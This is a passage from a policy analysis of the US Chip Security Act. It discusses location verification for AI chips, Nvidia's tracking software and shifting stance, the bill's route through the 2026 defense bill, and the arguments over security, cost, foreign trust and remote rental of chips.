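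Both groups favor combining the methods, which makes sense because the methods fail in different circumstances. A ping can't follow a chip in a shipping container, but a registry could show that the chip should have come online by now. If 900 of 1,000 chips respond quickly from Malaysia, the inspectors can spend their visit looking for the other 100.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has built a location check into Fleet Intelligence, software it announced in December 2025 to help data center owners monitor the condition of their chips. The software uses communication delays with Nvidia's servers to indicate which country a chip is in. The location feature was due to come first to Blackwell chips, according to a summary of Reuters' reporting in APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*. Nvidia confirmed the feature to Reuters but would not say whether it could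 prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reported.

At first, customers could choose whether to install the software. Honest companies could use it to prove where their chips were, but a smuggler could decline to install it. Rajaraman and colleagues add that the operator can disable or remove the software after installing it.

Nvidia has since made it less voluntary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company told cloud providers in the region to join a monitoring program if they wanted official partner status. Then, on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

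Neoclouds are a sensible place to start, since front companies posing as cloud providers are one of the two main smuggling routes in Grunewald and Fist's model. But as Voltgrid News noted, Nvidia did not announce a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia said the software currently reaches more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone, the Singapore company with the unexplained gap in its inventory, imported at least 136,000.

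Older chips may also fall outside the requirement. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and H200. The product may be more of a limit than the chips themselves, because engineers have already built a rudimentary ping-based check for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

A company policy is also weaker than a law. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a customer that doesn't comply, but this won't deter a shell company that has already bought all the chips it wants. Nvidia could also drop the policy, and it doesn't bind other chip designers such as AMD.

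### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in the November interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story, Newsroom America reported.

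Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his memory of an unrecorded conversation is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was already available (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The H100 prototype supports their view. So does Fleet Intelligence, because Nvidia probably wouldn't tell foreign customers to use its software for location audits if it thought the idea unworkable.

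It is fairer to criticize the software as untested. Running it on 100,000 chips shows that it works for owners who cooperate, but doesn't show whether it can withstand owners who try to cheat.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside complicated infrastructure and their location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check can still show that the chip isn't in Shenzhen. It can't show who is using the chip, which is a reason to have other controls as well.

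Ping-based checks look feasible now for new chips with an internet connection. They would probably take more engineering work for older chips, and Commerce would need to rely on inspections or statements for data centers that stay offline.

### Does tracking make chips less secure?

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Even the suspicion that its chips have such features could hurt its business, including backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. On July 31, 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, citing claims that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

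Location checks could also create a security risk, because any software that answers messages from outside may contain a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Supporters reply that ping-based checks use the attestation already in the chips and need no remote shutdown. This is mostly right for a narrowly designed check. The server needs only the chip's signature and response time, not access to what the chip is computing, and the chip doesn't have to carry out any command beyond answering. The check adds some risk, but it should be small compared with that of the remote-management software that data centers already run.

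Supporters' reply is weaker on kill switches. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favor of the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes does not ban them; it only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them. The study in the bill as introduced also covers changing how illicitly acquired chips function, which could include disabling them, though two later versions make that topic optional. Before he introduced the bill, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

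Nvidia has some reason to fear that tracking would lead to remote control. The 5G design by Rajaraman and colleagues combines the two. It lets a chip compute only while the chip holds a short-lived permission, which it renews by passing a location check, so cutting off the chip's radio eventually stops it. Anyone who could block those renewals could halt a compliant data center. By contrast, a mistake in a ping-based check that only reports failures to BIS would lead at worst to an unnecessary investigation.

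## The bill's path through Congress and the case for and against it

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried twice to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, the NDAA. They failed in 2025. By early December 2026 they were close to succeeding, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text of that year's NDAA.

### The failed attempt in 2025

Members of Congress like to attach their bills to the NDAA because it is very likely to pass. Congress has approved one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The House and Senate each write a version, negotiators merge the two, and both chambers vote on the result. Negotiators can drop an attached bill at any point before that final vote.

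In August 2025, supporters drafted the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House's defense bill for fiscal year 2026. The amendment was not included in the final law, and the bill returned to the slower committee process.

Another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, got further that year but was dropped from the defense package before the final vote. Sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, it would have made chip companies offer their best products to American buyers before selling them to China. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied to remove it from the package, with White House backing. Banks has said that the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

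The Chip Security Act also lacked an important ally in Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. When the Senate passed a fiscal 2026 defense bill 77 to 20, the committee's *Scott Advances Housing, National Security, and Supply Chain Wins in NDAA* highlighted three of his priorities in it, which concerned housing, military bases and supply chains, not AI chips.

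### From committee to the defense bill in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its rewritten version of the bill on March 26, 2026, by a reported vote of 42–0. Prosecutors had unsealed the $2.5 billion smuggling indictment a week before the vote, and the second case became public the day before it.

The committee text also required less of companies than the introduced text, which probably made a unanimous vote easier. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The association criticized the bill on March 2, a few weeks before the vote. But the July 2025 draft had already doubled the time allowed for studying further safeguards, so its criticism in March can't explain all of the changes.

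In July 2026, the bill found a place in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer together. Two other bills joined it:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment.

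The Chip Security Act is the mildest of the three bills, since it bans no sales. Packaging it with the other two brings it more supporters but also exposes it to opposition aimed at them. If the White House opposed the AI Overwatch Act, negotiators might remove only that bill, or they might drop the whole package to save time.

Both sides then lobbied for months. On August 27, three conservative groups (American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action) urged House leaders to pass the three bills, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed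 Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

In November, reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the bills more urgency. Huang resigned on November 12, and the company announced his return 11 days later (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation*, 2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company in between. Nvidia said its board had consulted senior US officials and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. A Justice Department official said on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

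Lawmakers and advocates thought the controversy made the bills more likely to pass, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That seems right, but the controversy can't be why the bills got into the defense package, because the manager's amendment came four months earlier.

Scott gave his approval on December 3, shortly before opening a hearing with Huang. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called it the first time he had signaled support for the bills. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Faisal added that leaders expected to release the package within days. Neither chamber had yet voted on a final text.

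### The White House and the Commerce Department

The White House had not publicly committed to the bill. It did not comment to Reuters on the three measures in November. On the day of the hearing, spokesperson Matthew Middleton said that America's most advanced chips must go to American AI developers, "not Chinese shell companies" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The bill would serve that goal, but he was defending the administration's existing policy rather than endorsing new legislation.

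President Trump could veto the defense bill, but to block chip tracking that way he would have to reject the year's entire defense policy. Quiet pressure on the negotiators is a more realistic threat, and it worked against the GAIN AI Act. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that supports the three bills, told Reuters that winning over the White House was the remaining hurdle. He argued that the news about Huang had made it harder for the administration to side with Nvidia against Congress.

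The Commerce Department's attitude may matter more after enactment, because the bill would let Commerce choose the kind of check and, in some versions, whether companies must report failures. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, led a campaign to sell more chips to China and spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such frequent contact gives Congress a reason to write the important duties into the law instead of leaving them to the department, though it doesn't prove that Nvidia would get a weak rule.

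The Senate Banking Committee wants to question Lutnick on December 17 and has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he has said he will. If the defense bill is still unfinished by then, senators could ask him how he would use the choices the bill gives him.

### How Nvidia's position changed

A former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia told Reuters that the company is widely seen as the bill's biggest opponent. Reuters reported that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that chips were being smuggled until prosecutors brought smuggling charges in 2025. If the denial had been true, there would have been little reason to track chips.

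Huang took a very different view at the December 2026 hearing, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He said the same of Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the unexplained gap in its inventory, which Nvidia is still investigating.

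Nvidia has also gone from offering its location software as an option to planning to require it for foreign neoclouds. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented the software as a tool against smuggling and said he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He called for industry and government to work together.

This still falls short of supporting the Chip Security Act. The written testimony doesn't mention the bill. It says that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply, which would be just as true if Congress rejected the bill. At the hearing, Banks accused Huang of now claiming to favor legislation that Nvidia had paid lobbyists to defeat, and Huang replied that he didn't recall the comment.

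Nvidia's new position nevertheless makes it harder to oppose the bill in principle. Nvidia now agrees that smuggling happens, that software can help detect it, and that companies can't solve the problem alone. It can still reasonably dispute details, such as which customers need checks and how much information BIS should get.

### Would foreign buyers lose trust in US chips?

Opponents fear that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report their location to satisfy an American law. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia planning a data center that will run for years may worry that a location check will later become a way to shut its chips down, or that details of its inventory will leak to competitors. If enough companies bought Chinese chips instead, the United States would lose sales and influence. Huang's testimony starts from a similar premise, that America is best served when the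 world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, has also argued that the three bills could undermine US competitiveness.

Huang told senators that some customers or countries might not accept Nvidia's tracking software. His remark supports the opponents' concern, but it also suggests an advantage of a law over a company policy. If only Nvidia insists on tracking, a reluctant customer can buy from AMD. Under the Chip Security Act, AMD's restricted chips would need checks too, so Nvidia would not lose business to an American rival by requiring them. The customer could still turn to a Chinese supplier.

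Beijing's reactions are the most direct evidence of foreign distrust, but they are open to interpretation. China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown on July 31, 2025, 12 weeks after Senator Cotton introduced the bill. No US law required tracking at the time. Opponents can fairly argue that merely proposing a requirement gave Beijing something to use against an American company. Supporters can reply that China raised its suspicions without such a law in place, so rejecting the bill would not remove them.

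In July 2026, Beijing denounced the move to put the three bills in the defense package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its objection is weak evidence about location checks, because the package would also restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, and China would object to those restrictions even if every foreign buyer fully trusted American chips.

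Beijing is also a poor guide to what buyers in Malaysia or Brazil think, because it wants Chinese companies to get restricted chips and other countries to buy Chinese ones. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds will provide better evidence once it takes effect. If many of them switch suppliers, the trust argument will look much stronger. If they install the software and keep buying, the harm to trust is probably small.

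Supporters can also cite Cotton's argument that tracking could lead to looser export controls. But the bill doesn't guarantee that, so companies in a country like Malaysia would have to take on the burden of tracking before knowing whether the controls would be loosened.

### Expert review and the cost to companies

In a joint letter, trade associations asked for experts to review the bill's requirements before Congress imposes them. The request is sensible because nobody has tested the verification methods against determined smugglers.

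The later drafts meet much of the request. The committee text requires Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before it chooses a method. The June 2026 revision adds a study before Commerce writes the rule. The remaining objection is that Congress would commit itself to some kind of check before it saw the study. Given how much smuggling the existing rules have failed to stop, that commitment seems reasonable, provided Commerce can still reject methods that don't work.

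Six companies wrote in support of the bill in June 2026. Some of them sell location technology and would profit from the requirement, so their letter is weaker evidence than an endorsement from a company that would only have to pay, though they may well know more about the technology than most members of Congress. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells the chips and would bear some of the burden. The outside tests of location methods deserve more weight than the views of Nvidia or the six companies.

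Compliance costs alone don't give companies a strong reason to oppose the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's upper limit of $214 million a year is small next to the $2.4 billion Nvidia made in one quarter from selling less-advanced chips in China, according to Faisal. Delayed shipments would be a more serious problem if BIS wrote a vague rule and exporters had to wait to find out whether a particular check was good enough.

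Some opponents object to attaching the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues for leaving the chip measures out to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Attaching bills to the NDAA reduces debate, since few members will reject a whole defense bill over one provision. But the Chip Security Act has had a committee vote and more than a year of public argument, which is more scrutiny than many additions to the NDAA receive.

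### Should Congress fund BIS instead?

Another proposal is to give BIS more money instead of putting new duties on companies. BIS is clearly short of staff.

IAPS estimates that running the servers for ping-based checks would cost at most $12.5 million a year. As a rough comparison, the same money would pay for about 52 more staff at the $240,000 per employee that the Congressional Budget Office assumes. That would be a large improvement for an agency with one officer in a region full of transit countries. The new staff could do things a ping cannot, including investigating shell companies, interviewing resellers and following shipments.

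Investigators would still need location checks to know where to look, and Congress can afford both. Even $25 million a year is small next to the $2.5 billion of servers in one alleged smuggling scheme. But opponents have a good point if Congress passes the bill without the money, because BIS would receive reports of missing chips and have too few people to investigate them. The ten extra employees in the budget office's estimate would mostly do other work.

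### Renting chips remotely

Location checks do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries over the internet. Scott raised this at the hearing, citing reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Renting limits what the Chip Security Act can achieve on its own. If smuggling becomes harder, some buyers will rent chips instead, so China will lose less computing power than the intercepted chips would have provided. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, who supports all three bills, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The Chip Security Act covers only certain advanced chips, and even a perfect tag would not reveal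 who is renting them.

The November BIS rule on remote access addresses only part of the problem because it depends on what the exporter knows, and customers can hide who they are. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang answered that their users are "not my customers" and that identifying end users is a real problem. A Chinese company might also stay under the rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100s by splitting its rentals among data centers. Renting 500 from each of five centers would provide 2,500, though whether that stays under the threshold depends on how BIS adds them up. The AI Overwatch Act contains further language on remote access, which is one reason its supporters want the bills to pass together.

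Stopping smuggling is still worthwhile. A data center can cut off a customer who rents its chips as soon as it discovers who the customer is, and the US government can pressure the data center. Once a smuggled chip is in Shenzhen, its new owner can use it for years, including for military work that the owner would never risk doing on someone else's computers.

Location checks could also help BIS enforce the rental rules. To find out who is using the chips in a Malaysian data center, investigators first need to know that the chips are there. With a record of locations, they would know which companies to ask for customer lists and how much computing power those customers should account for. Under the committee text, however, Commerce may decide not to keep such a record.
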